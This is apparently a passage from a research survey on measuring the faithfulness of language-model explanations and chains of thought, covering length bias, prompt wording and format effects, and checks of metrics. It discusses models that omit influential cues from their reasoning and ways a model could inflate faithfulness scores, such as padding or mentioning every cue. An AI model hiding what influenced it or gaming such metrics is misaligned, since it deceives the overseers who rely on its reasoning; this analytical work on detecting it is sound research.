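Researchers met the same problem with highlights, where it is easier to see because the metric acts directly on the highlighted words. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, studied two widely used scores. If X is the input, R the highlighted tokens and ŷ the model's predicted label, then

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | X) − p(ŷ | R))

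comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ | X) − p(ŷ | X without R))

Sufficiency is high if the model's confidence in its answer holds up when the input is only the highlight. Comprehensiveness is high if that confidence drops when the highlight is removed. Zhao and Aletras rescale both scores by comparing them with the model's prediction for a blank input.

A highlight of the entire input gets the maximum score for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Keeping the highlighted text changes nothing, and removing it leaves a blank input, which gives the maximum comprehensiveness after rescaling. But readers can't learn from this highlight which words mattered, just as they can't from an explanation that copies the input to pass the CT.

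The scores also rise well before that extreme. Zhao and Aletras tested highlights on four tasks: predicting the sentiment of short film reviews, the topics of news articles and the results of medical trials, and reading comprehension. Both scores generally rose as the highlights got longer, including for random highlights. The rise was weaker for comprehensiveness on the medical abstracts, perhaps because deleting six of 300 tokens can remove everything relevant to the task.

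The scores generally became worse at telling real highlights from random ones as the highlights got longer. On the reading comprehension task, highlights covering 30% of the text scored higher than those covering 20%, so choosing a length by score would have favored 30%, even though the scores at that length were worse at separating real highlights from random ones.

One remedy is to average over several lengths. Zhao and Aletras did this for the standard scores, using highlights of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the input. They also proposed "soft" versions that need no fixed length. These randomly mask part of every token's internal representation, in proportion to the importance the highlighting method assigned it, rather than deleting some tokens and keeping others. In most comparisons, the soft versions were better at scoring real highlights above random ones.

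Another remedy is to fix how much of the input each highlight covers, which takes some care if the highlights have different forms. Sun distinguishes highlights that score single tokens from those that score interactions between pairs of tokens or between longer spans. Deleting the top five items would remove five tokens if each item is a single token, up to ten for pairs, and possibly many more for spans, so a fair comparison has to remove the same number of tokens each time.

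Equal token counts are a less natural standard for free-text explanations than for highlights. Removing any ten-token highlight takes away the same amount of the input, but two ten-token explanations can make very different numbers of claims about it.

### Adjusting the score for length

Researchers who compare chatbots have tried to remove the effect of length statistically. In AlpacaEval, a language model acts as a judge, choosing between a chatbot's response and a reference response, and it tends to prefer the longer one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the chatbot's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then uses it to calculate how often the judge would prefer the chatbot's response if both were equally long.

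A similar model for faithfulness scores could be

score = model effect + question effect + c × length + error

Here c is the average change in score per extra token after removing differences between models and between questions. For the invented table above, c would correctly be negative if the model effects are included. The experimenter could then report each model's predicted score at one common length.

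Using regression to adjust scores for length can remove real merit along with the reward for length. Suppose a metric gives 0.1 for each real cause an explanation names and nothing for length itself, and each cause takes 20 words to name. A regression of score on length will then have a slope of 0.005 per word. If a 100-word explanation names five real causes, adjusting its score to a length of 60 words subtracts 0.2, which is the credit for two causes that the explanation did name.

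The objection applies less to chatbots, where most people would consider a preference for longer responses a fault in the judge. A metric for explanations should partly measure how many real causes an explanation names. If the experimenter knows the causes, for instance because she planted them, she can add the number of correctly named causes to the regression, and c will then come closer to measuring the reward for length alone. Without that count, I would report both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, using the adjusted one as a check on the other.

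### Counting completeness as a merit

Some researchers want explanations to include more. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, study chains of thought as a way of supervising models. They argue that any long, serial reasoning must pass through the written text, so the text can act as the model's working memory. Omitting a factor is a serious problem for an overseer who relies on this text, whereas including an unnecessary one only adds a little reading time.

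Meek and colleagues combine verbosity and faithfulness into a single monitorability score. *Verbosity* is whether the chain of thought lists every factor needed to solve the task. Several strong models each list those factors for a question, Claude 4 Sonnet merges the lists, and a smaller judge model checks whether the tested model's chain of thought mentions each factor. They measure *faithfulness* with a hint test, in which the same judge checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges a planted cue.

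DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 78.3%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking at 68.8%. The reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 67.3%, compared with 42.2% for the non-reasoning model Qwen 2.5 72B. The gaps between the two kinds of model were largest on a cue that offered unethically obtained information, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores were lowest on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest of the three datasets.

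Verbosity in this sense measures how many of the listed factors a chain of thought names, not how many words it uses. A short chain of thought that names every factor would get full marks. Adding irrelevant or repeated text should not change the score, and neither should shortening the text while keeping every factor. Copying the question could raise the score, though, if some of the listed factors already appear there.

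A bigger difficulty is that the list of factors comes from other models and describes what the task requires, which may not be what the tested model used. A model that guessed from a superficial pattern and then listed the standard considerations would get the maximum verbosity score. This part of the score is therefore closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Ineffective cues raise a similar issue. In 67 to 76% of cases, the models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue. Earlier tests of this kind mostly excluded these cases or counted them as faithful. Meek and colleagues instead penalize a model for not mentioning the cue, while the phi-CCT would count the mention as an error. An overseer may well want to know that someone tried to influence the model, even if the attempt failed. But under Meek and colleagues' scoring, a model can improve its score by mentioning every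 cue, as it can on the CT.

Meek and colleagues find that higher verbosity goes with higher faithfulness, and that reasoning models score higher on both. Reasoning models also write longer chains of thought, which gives them more room to mention a cue and to list factors, so it would be useful to compare them with other models at matched lengths. Meek and colleagues don't recommend unlimited length, because the models' performance got worse once their reasoning passed a certain point.

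### Refining an explanation until it scores well

Length effects matter most when someone is trying to raise the score. A small bonus for extra words may not change the ranking of models that weren't tuned for the metric, but an optimizer that tries many versions of an explanation can keep raising the score by adding words. Reports of an improvement should therefore state how length changed and whether a metric not used in the optimization also improved.

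Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, start from the idea that contradicting a faithful explanation should shift the model's prediction. The earlier preprint, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model that says "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. Its explanation is that similar poles push each other away. Another model writes the contrary statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the experimenters add this to the question. The answer changes to "yes", so the explanation counts as faithful. In symbols, the score for an explanation E of input X is

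S = f(X) − f(X | not E)

where f is the model's output. In practice, the preprint reports how often the answer changes.

The answer might also change because the model accepts what it is told. A model that reads "similar poles pull each other closer" may change its answer even if it originally answered from memory, without using the fact that similar poles repel. An explanation that gives away the answer could score especially well, because its opposite gives away the opposite answer.

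FaithLM then uses the score to improve the explanation. An explainer model is given its earlier explanations with their scores and writes a new one intended to score higher. This repeats until the answer changes or the process reaches the preprint's limit of 20 steps. On medical exam questions, 95.7% of FaithLM's explanations had a contrary that changed the answer, compared with 69.6% for a baseline that wrote each explanation in a single pass.

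Much of that gain could come from having more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, three attempts would succeed on 97% of questions. Even with a 15% chance per attempt, 20 attempts would succeed on 96%. Real attempts are not independent, since for some questions every explanation will fail. But the tested model also answered with some randomness, so an answer could change by chance, and the loop stops as soon as one does. A fairer comparison would give the baseline 20 attempts without showing it the scores, then test each method's final explanations again.

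The 2024 preprint does not report the length of the explanations. All three optimized requests it prints ask for concise or succinct explanations, which hints that this metric might favor short ones. One also asks the explainer not to repeat the original input. But the optimizer had been told to keep its requests concise, and that instruction may have carried over into what they asked for. Length could also matter because the exact opposite of a paragraph is harder to write than that of a sentence, so a long explanation may get a contrary statement that contradicts only part of it. Shortening the explanations while keeping their reasons would show whether that matters.

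The preprint's only other check compared the explanations with human-written ones. FaithLM's were more similar to these than the baselines' were, which is evidence of plausibility. The preprint did not test the refined explanations with a second faithfulness metric, so its results don't show whether they became more faithful or only better at passing this test.

### Changing the answer to fit the explanation

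Luo and colleagues instead leave the explanation unchanged and edit the question. The tested model first answers a question and explains its answer. An auxiliary model then removes from the question every concept that the explanation didn't credit with influencing the answer, and the tested model answers the edited question without seeing its first response. For example, if the explanation for choosing a nurse didn't credit gender, the second answer can't depend on gender unless the auxiliary model failed to remove it.

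They judged the method by three metrics. The first, the acknowledgment rate from hint tests, reaches 100% by construction because the method deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't credit, so that rate is not evidence that the explanations got better. The method was not designed to maximize the other two, Matton and colleagues' correlation across concepts and NSG. The table gives both scores before and after the removal, on questions with hints and on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes.

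| Questions | Tested model | Concept correlation, before | Concept correlation, after | NSG, before | NSG, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.873 | −0.083 | 0.211 |
| Hints | Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.924 | −0.190 | 0.125 |
| BBQ | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| BBQ | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| BBQ | Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.102 | 0.134 |

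On the hint questions, there were large gains on both metrics that the method isn't guaranteed to improve. Luo and colleagues had selected these questions because the hint changed the answer, so there was a clear hidden influence to remove. On BBQ the gains were smaller, the intervals overlapped, and Qwen3.5-27B's NSG fell slightly. The metrics also aren't fully independent, because the same auxiliary model, Qwen3.5-27B, selected the concepts to remove, judged which concepts the explanations credited, and made the predictions for NSG.

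A simpler intervention in the same study shows why one metric isn't enough. Luo and colleagues told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of influential hints that the explanations credited fell from 22.5% to 1.9%, while the concept correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.475. Faithfulness therefore appeared to fall sharply by the first metric and improve by the second. The first metric covers only the cases where the hint still influenced the answer. The second also reflects how much influence the hint has overall, so it can improve if the hint loses influence.

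The main results don't include explanation length, which could have changed in either direction. A reduced question has fewer concepts to discuss, so the second explanation may well be shorter. A first explanation long enough to credit every concept in the question could also weaken the method, because the auxiliary model would have nothing to remove and the second answer would depend on the same things as the first. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address explanations that credit concepts with no effect. It would therefore be worth running the method with both concise and comprehensive first explanations.

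### Training a model to be predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the model by rewarding chains of thought that allow a second model, the simulator, to predict its answer to a different version of the question. In one setting, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the simulator predicts the model's answer when the cue is removed. A good chain of thought attributes the answer to the cue if and only if the cue changed the answer.

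If a chain of thought misleads the simulator, the tested model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it explicitly states the cue's influence. Hase and Potts then train the model to produce the successful chains and avoid the misleading ones. The reward takes into account whether the chain of thought helps or harms the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone. They report that rewriting is five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

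In the other setting, a language model writes more varied questions, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Hase and Potts kept only the questions on which the tested model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. This helps guard against explanations improving predictions merely by supplying facts. A simulator that answered these questions from its own knowledge would mispredict the tested model's answers, so extra facts about the subject help only if they bring its prediction closer to what the tested model would say.

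Training improved the simulator's performance by 35 points on questions with cues, but by only 2 points on the more varied questions. Training also helped more than asking the models for more reasoning effort or describing the test to them. Since more effort normally produces a longer chain of thought, this is some evidence that length does not explain the larger gain from training. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model that reasons for longer may not add text that helps the simulator. Padding and shortening the chains of thought from before and after training would test this more directly.

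The larger gain is in *G-mean*, which combines the true and false positive rates from the previous sections:

G-mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

The G-mean is 0 for a model that always claims to have relied on the cue and for one that never does. But random claims can raise the score of a model that seldom makes the claim. Suppose a model's chains of thought make it in 10% of the cases where the cue changed the answer and never otherwise. If the simulator goes by those claims, the G-mean is 0.32. If the model now adds the claim at random to 40% of the remaining chains of thought, it makes the claim in 46% of the cases where the cue changed the answer and 40% of the others, and the G-mean rises to 0.53. The phi-CCT would fall. Claims made entirely at random can't bring the G-mean above 0.5, so the final G-mean and the two rates show more than the size of the gain about whether a model has learned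 when to make the claim.

Both headline gains measure how well a simulator predicts the model's answers, which is also what the training rewarded, so they are not evidence of improvement on a different kind of faithfulness metric. Hase and Potts tested whether the training carried over to new cues by training on six types and testing on six others. The improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an answer. A model that had learned to report that a professor's support for B led it to choose B did not become better at reporting that someone's doubts about B led it to avoid B.

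## What happens when the follow-up prompt or output format changes

An experimenter can ask for an explanation in much the same way with "Why did you say that?" or "Briefly, what led you to this answer?", and can request the reply as a paragraph, a bulleted list or labeled fields that a program can read. Experimenters often use only one wording and one format. If another reasonable choice would have changed which model looked more faithful, the ranking is weak evidence of which model is more faithful.

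### What should stay the same

Whether a change in score is a fault depends on what the new request changed. Suppose a model explains a diagnosis by writing "he is in his forties and his cholesterol is normal". When asked for a list, it writes "age: 40 to 50" and "cholesterol: normal". The reasons are the same, so the scores should match, apart from random error. If the list scores higher, the metric is at fault, perhaps because the scoring program looks for the word "age", which appears only in the list. An experimenter can check for this by converting the lists into sentences and scoring both versions, without running the model again.

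The second request might instead lead the model to cite the patient's blood pressure. If the explanation is post-hoc and the experimenter keeps the same answer in the conversation, the model has given two accounts of one decision. Both may be partly true, because the diagnosis could depend on all three readings, but the explanation is unstable. A sound metric should show which account is better. If age strongly affected the diagnosis and blood pressure didn't, the first account should score higher.

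When the explanation is a chain of thought, a new prompt may change how the model makes its decision. A model told to consider each test result in turn may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons than one told to consider the patient as a whole. Each chain of thought could be faithful to its own decision, so their faithfulness scores don't have to match.

Post-hoc explanations can have this problem too if the original question includes the request for an explanation, because the model reads the request before it answers and the request could affect the answer. A cleaner experiment gets the answer first and asks for the explanation in a later message, trying each wording on a separate copy of the same conversation. This also works for tests that alter the input, because the model can answer both the original and altered questions before it is asked to explain.

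### Three explanations that the model can check

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy tested several wordings in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They used *self-consistency checks*, in which a model's explanation says how its answer should respond to a change in the input, and the experimenters make that change. Suppose a model rejects a resume that mentions a women's chess club. It could explain itself in three ways:

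- In a *counterfactual* explanation, the model edits the resume so that it would give the opposite answer, for example by changing "women's chess club" to "chess club". The explanation passes if the answer does change.
- In an *importance* explanation, the model lists the words without which it could not answer. A program replaces those words with the marker "REDACTED", and the explanation passes if the model can no longer answer.
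- In a *redaction* explanation, the model puts in the markers itself. The test is otherwise the same.

The model judges the edited text in a new session. In the original conversation, it might give the opposite answer only because the experimenters had just asked for an edit that would produce that answer.

These are useful for studying requests because scoring them doesn't require interpreting prose, though none of them is a free-text explanation in the usual sense.

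The experimenters varied each request in two ways. First, they asked the question impersonally, asked what "you" would answer, or asked what a human would answer. Second, for counterfactuals, they either named the answer they wanted or asked for the opposite of the current one; for the other two types of explanation, they used either "REDACTED" or "REMOVED" as the marker. They tried the resulting six prompts for each type on Llama 2 70B. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), answering multiple-choice questions about a passage (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE).

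None of these variations had much effect on the share of explanations that passed. This is reassuring, but the result is narrow because it covers one model and prompts that differed by only a few words. All of the prompts told the model not to add any further explanation, whereas a request for ordinary prose leaves it far more freedom over what to mention.

The average pass rate can also stay stable when individual explanations do not. If 70% of explanations pass under each of two prompt wordings, the verdicts could agree on every question or on as few as 40% of them. Experimenters should also report how often a question gets the same verdict under both wordings.

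### The type of explanation mattered more than the wording

Rewording had little effect, but changing the type of explanation had a large one. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful type for Llama 2, importance explanations for Mistral 7B, and redactions for Falcon 40B. An experimenter who used only one type could have picked any of the three models as the most faithful, depending on the type.

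The results also depended on the task. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were faithful only on film reviews, while its importance explanations were faithful only on RTE and bAbI-1. Larger models generally did better, with some exceptions. Mistral 7B was far better than every other model at listing the important words in film reviews, and Falcon 40B did worse than Falcon 7B at redaction on bAbI-1. The Falcon result is odd because bAbI-1 is an artificial task in which only two words, a person and a place, matter to a human reader.

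Importance and redaction explanations are meant to give the same information in different formats. Llama 2 70B did about equally well on both, but Falcon 40B did much better at redaction on film reviews and MCTest. Madsen and colleagues suggest that redaction may be easier because language models probably have built-in mechanisms for copying text.

Falcon may also have removed more words when it redacted the text itself, since the prompt set no limit. A model could pass by redacting the entire text, though the researchers did not see this happen. To test whether the amount mattered, a program could count the words Falcon redacted, then remove the same number using Falcon's importance list. If the gap disappeared, it would come from the amount of text removed and not from better knowledge of which words mattered.

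Another weakness of the comparison between models is that the researchers scored each model on its own set of questions. They discarded refusals and kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly, so a less accurate model may be left with only the easy ones. Excluding wrong answers was reasonable, because a model that mistakes a positive review for a negative one could pass a request for a negative version without editing anything.

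Madsen and colleagues think that even one wording that produces unfaithful explanations is a significant problem, because users phrase requests in their own ways and may not question the reply. They also acknowledge that a failure under one prompt does not show that the model cannot explain itself, since another prompt might have worked. Both points seem right. The lowest score across wordings is relevant to a user who might choose any of them, and the highest better indicates what the model can do.

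### When the model misunderstands the request

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, also asked models for counterfactuals. They used 200 short extracts from film reviews, which the models labeled positive or negative, and 200 titles of food recalls, which the models sorted into six types of hazard. After each answer, they asked for a version of the text that would flip the model's assessment while changing as few words as possible. These are the percentages of counterfactuals that did change the answer:

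| Model | Food recalls (%) | Film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11 | 39 |
| Gemma 7B | 41 | 95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 94 |

In the failures on food recalls, the Gemma models often found the important word but put it in bold instead of replacing it, so "salmonella" stayed in the title. Llama 3 replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the correct label stayed the same.

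All three models identified relevant words, as an importance explanation should, but they failed because they did not produce the kind of edit the test required. A low counterfactual score can therefore mean that a model can't identify what its answer depends on, or that it can but misinterpreted the request.

Randl and colleagues suggest that naming the target hazard type could help. This is plausible because "flip" leaves only one option when there are two labels, but five when there are six. However, they did not compare prompts, so they did not measure the effect of wording. The models were also much worse at the food task, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight here) of 0.30 to 0.36, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 on film reviews.

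In Madsen and colleagues' study, naming the target made little difference for Llama 2 70B. This is weak evidence against the suggestion, because that model's counterfactuals were faithful only on film reviews, where the target is obvious anyway.

### The answers that the test allows

The output format includes the list of permitted answers, which can limit the score of even a perfect explanation. Randl and colleagues tested importance explanations by masking words and checking whether the label changed. When they masked an entire food title, Gemma 2B always answered "biological", which was also its answer for 30% of the original titles. No choice of words to mask could have changed the label for those titles. On film reviews, masking the entire text changed the label only about half the time.

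Llama 3 sometimes pointed out that the text was missing, although the prompt didn't offer that as an option. It did so for 83% of the fully masked food titles but only 19% of the fully masked reviews.

Madsen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by including "unknown" among the permitted answers. But their check depends on how readily a model answers "unknown". A model that always guesses would fail every importance and redaction test, even if it had listed exactly the right words. Experimenters should therefore mask the whole input and report how often each model changes its answer or says "unknown". That share is roughly the highest score any explanation could get.

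### Changing the model's role

Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of the task prompt on Qwen3-32B, using their heart disease, income and breast cancer datasets. For heart disease, the prompt called the model a medical diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. The roles for the other datasets also ranged from general to specialist. They measured NSG, the share of a predictor's errors that the explanations remove.

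| Role | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.2 | 80.5 | 27.4 | 23.7 to 30.8 |
| Professional | 71.4 | 79.9 | 29.9 | 26.4 to 33.4 |
| Specialist | 71.3 | 78.9 | 26.3 | 22.8 to 29.7 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that the wording had no significant effect. The intervals overlap, but they are too wide to rule out an effect large enough to matter. The largest difference is 3.6 points, and its margin of error would be about 5 points if the two estimates were independent. In the main results, a fall of 3.6 points would move Qwen3-32B from second to ninth of the 18 models if the other models' scores stayed the same. Comparing the roles question by question would probably give a more precise estimate.

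The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-up request, because the model's role changed too. A model may diagnose patients differently as a cardiologist than as a general assistant, and without explanations, its answers were slightly harder to predict in the two expert roles. The heart disease prompts also worded the request differently, from "provide a detailed explanation" to "providing your reasoning". The answer format stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show what would happen if it changed.

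In the main experiment, Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model wrote its answer or its explanation first, so the results don't depend entirely on one order. But the NSG scores then average over post-hoc explanations and explanations that could have influenced the answer. A model might do well in one order and badly in the other, and the average would not show this.

### Reasoning traces and explanations for the user

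A model that reasons before answering produces a reasoning trace as well as an explanation for the user, and the user could treat either as the model's explanation. The Qwen 3 models' traces had a lower NSG than their explanations for the user. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is because only the explanation responds to an explicit request for the important features, and because predictors may have trouble finding the relevant parts of a long trace.

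If the second reason is the main one, the difference comes from presentation. The trace could contain all the same reasons as the explanation, and a more capable predictor might extract them. An experimenter could test this by having another model shorten each trace to the length of a normal explanation without adding any reasons. If the shortened traces scored as well as the explanations, the full traces' lower score would come from their presentation.

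The amount of reasoning also affects the score. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's NSG was 33.9% with reasoning turned off and 39.8% at the highest setting, while GPT-5.2's rose from 31.6% to 36.4%. Mayne and colleagues describe the returns to more reasoning as limited, and in their main analysis GPT-5.2's differences were within the margin of error. A model that reasons for longer may decide differently, so such a difference would not be a fault in the metric. But a comparison between two models should state the reasoning setting used for each.

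### Explaining before or after the answer

*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) is the first version of their paper on explanation length. They inserted words into the input and tested both orders, explaining before answering and answering before explaining. Models that explained first tended to be more confident in their answers because the answers followed from the explanations they had just written, so fewer of the insertions changed the answer probabilities moderately.

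Asking a model to explain before it answers, rather than after, changes what influences the answer, and so what the explanation should report. Suppose an inserted word lowers the probability of "neutral" from 60% to 45% when the model answers first. If the model explains first, its explanation may commit it to one answer, and the same word could then move the probability from 98% to 97%, or from 98% to 3%. Mentioning the word therefore counts differently toward faithfulness in the two orders, even if the explanations are identical.

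The earlier Llama 2 results, in which explaining first lowered the CCT on one dataset and raised it on another, therefore don't show that either order is more faithful in general. Experimenters who compare the two orders should report how many insertions changed the answer in each. They could also score only the insertions that changed the answer in both, although these words would be unusually influential.

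### Replies that a program cannot read

A metric can score an explanation only if the explanation can be extracted from the model's reply. Siegel and colleagues excluded the Gemma 1 and OLMo 1 model families because their program could not reliably parse the models' replies. The instruction-tuned Gemma 1 models often added bold formatting even when the prompt told them not to. The OLMo 1 models wrote extra explanations after the answer but before the label marking where the explanation should start.

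Strict parsing can discard text that a faithfulness test is supposed to assess. In the OLMo 1 case, if the program had read only what came after the label, it could have missed a reason the model gave a line earlier. Leaving these models out was better than scoring them on part of their explanations, but it limits the results to models that follow the format.

The same problem can occur in just one setting. OLMo 2 13B-Instruct often gave invalid replies when it had to explain first and had seen no sample explanations, but the 7B version did not.

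Siegel and colleagues counted an unreadable reply as a wrong answer when they measured accuracy. There is no equally natural rule for faithfulness, because an unreadable explanation is not necessarily unfaithful. One solution is to report the range of possible scores. Suppose 100 insertions change the answer, 80 of the new explanations are readable, and 48 of those mention the inserted word. The usual score would be 48/80, or 0.60. If none of the other 20 explanations mentioned the word, the score would be 0.48, and if all of them did, it would be 0.68. When one model scores slightly higher than another, the unreadable explanations may account for the difference.

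A format that every model can follow may still limit the score. Suppose a patient description has eight features, and changing only one of them would change the diagnosis. If the reply must list exactly three features, at least two of them will be irrelevant. Even if the list includes the right one, the correlation between the features named and those that change the diagnosis can't exceed 0.49. A model free to name a single feature could reach 1. The difference in scores between a fixed list and free prose would then partly reflect how many features the list requires.

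### Testing several wordings and formats together

This invented example shows how much can depend on wording. The scores could come from any metric where higher is better.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Model A looks clearly more faithful than Model B under the first wording and clearly less faithful under the third. Averaging doesn't settle which model is more faithful, because B has the higher mean and A the higher median. The means differ by only 0.01, far too little to support a ranking based on three wordings. The ranges are more informative, with A's scores varying by 0.18 and B's by 0.04. A developer who will always use the first wording should prefer A, but B is the safer choice if users will phrase the request themselves.

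The spread could also be random, since a model may write a different explanation each time it receives the same request. The experimenter therefore needs to repeat each condition. If each score in the table is an average of R runs, then

variance between wordings = variance due to wording + (variance between runs) / R

Suppose each wording is run five times, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. Chance would then contribute 0.0025 / 5 = 0.0005 to the variance. The variance of A's scores is 0.0084, so nearly all of it comes from the wording. B's variance is 0.0004, no more than chance would produce.

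Siegel and colleagues avoided random variation by having each model always choose its most likely next token. This makes a result repeatable, but a small change in wording could still lead to a different explanation. Mayne and colleagues took a single reply to each question in their main experiment, so the scores alone don't show how much variation is random and how much comes from wording.

The experimenter should treat formats the same way and *cross* them with the wordings, meaning that she tries every wording in every format. If she paired one wording with prose and another with a list, she couldn't tell whether the wording or the format had affected the score. Four wordings, three formats and five runs require 60 explanations of each answer, or 30,000 per model for 500 answers. That is a lot to generate with a large model, but for post-hoc explanations she needs to generate the answers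 only once.

Different wordings of the follow-up prompt should ask for the same content and roughly the same length, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effects of wording and length.

If rewording the follow-up prompt raises every model's score by 0.05, scores from different studies become hard to compare, but the order of the models doesn't change. A ranking becomes unreliable when a wording helps some models more than others. To detect this, the experimenter can rank the models under each combination of wording and format, then calculate the rank correlation between each pair of rankings. This test requires more than two models, because with only two, each correlation must be 1 or −1.

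Kendall's W, which Mayne and colleagues used to compare predictors, can summarize the agreement among all the rankings. W was 0.75 for their five individual predictors but 0.95 for panels of four predictors. Any two of those panels share three members, so they would tend to agree even if the individual predictors didn't. Averaging over overlapping sets of wordings would inflate W in the same way, so an experimenter should compare the individual wordings first.

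If the format does affect the scores, it may have changed the model's reasons or only how the metric scores them. To find out which, the experimenter can convert the prose explanations into lists and the lists into prose, without changing the reasons, and score all four sets. If the original lists score 0.24 and still score 0.25 as prose, while the original prose scores 0.34 in either form, then asking for a list led the model to give worse reasons. If the scores instead depend on the final form, the metric scores the same reasons differently in the two formats.

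Experimenters should also choose the wordings before they see any scores. If each developer reported the best of three wordings, A would beat B by 0.40 to 0.35, partly because A's scores vary more between wordings. Mayne and colleagues suggest using automatic prompt optimization to find requests that produce more faithful explanations. Anyone who does this should test the selected request on new questions and, as with FaithLM's refined explanations, with a second metric.

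## Checking a metric on explanations whose faithfulness is known

Researchers test a metric by building pairs of explanations where they know which is more faithful, then checking whether the metric scores that one higher. To build these pairs, they might randomize the model, hide part of the question from the explainer, or change a fact the model relies on.

### Randomizing the model

The idea comes from research on images. A *saliency map* marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most when a model classified a picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of the methods that draw these maps. One test replaces the trained model's weights with random ones. The other trains a new model on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. Both changes destroy the connection between the pictures and their correct labels, so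 a map that looks the same afterwards can't be used to learn anything about what the original model had learned.

Maps based on simple gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same however much of the model was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. The outline of a bird is a plausible explanation for the answer "bird", which may be why people found these maps convincing.

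However, whether a method passes can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did the ordinary gradient.

The test doesn't carry over directly to free text, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish. Its explanations would change completely, so every way of requesting them would pass. But an experimenter can use the same idea to test a metric F(x, y, e, M) by keeping the input x, answer y and explanation e fixed and replacing only the model M.

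Suppose a model concludes that a man does not have heart disease because his cholesterol is normal, and gives that reason. The experimenter then trains a second model on shuffled diagnoses, and it happens to give the same answer for this man. It is very unlikely to have relied on cholesterol, so a faithfulness metric should give the same explanation a lower score for the second model, on average over many such patients. A metric that measures only how closely an explanation resembles a human-written one cannot measure faithfulness, because its score doesn't depend on the model and would stay the same.

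### How often a metric prefers the better explanation

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* turns this kind of comparison into a number called *diagnosticity*. For a metric F and two explanations u and v of the same answer,

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

If a metric gives the better explanation the higher score in 150 of 200 pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 if there are no ties.

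The paper tested six metrics for highlights, using 8,000 pairs of highlights for each combination of model and dataset. In each pair, the less faithful highlight assigned random importance to every word. The other came from an established method, such as removing each word in turn and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. On the language model BERT, the established method's highlight scored better on comprehensiveness in 77% of pairs and on sufficiency in 74%.

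A third metric, which checks whether removing the single most important word changes the answer, reached only 8%. Removing one word seldom changes an answer, so the random highlight usually got the same score as the other one, and a tie counts as a failure.

Some of the pairs may be in the wrong order, since an established method can do worse than chance on a particular input. The paper proves that if the probability of a wrong order is at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true diagnosticity. For example, if a metric is right 90% of the time but 10% of the pairs are reversed, it will appear right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

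Some of the methods and metrics work in nearly the same way, which is a harder problem to notice. Comprehensiveness also removes words and measures the fall in probability, so it will tend to favor highlights chosen by removing words, even if that fall is a poor guide to what the model relies on.

### Explainers that see only part of the question

Random word scores have no good equivalent in free text, because a string of random words is not an explanation. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, weakened the explainer instead. Their task was natural language inference with a photograph as the premise. One model chose the answer, and a separate model normally wrote an explanation from the photograph, the hypothesis and the answer. They compared these explanations with ones written from only one of those three inputs.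 An explainer given only the answer "contradiction" can't point out what in the photograph contradicts the hypothesis, except by luck.

They used this test on their own metric, *Faithfulness-through-Counterfactuals* (FTC), which applies the logic of an explanation to a new hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a dog is barking at a girl, the model answers "entailment", and the explanation is that a dog is an animal. Then the model should also answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is that an animal is barking at the girl. FTC is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer to the new hypothesis and the answer the explanation's logic requires. In the version shown here, FTC can fall below zero.

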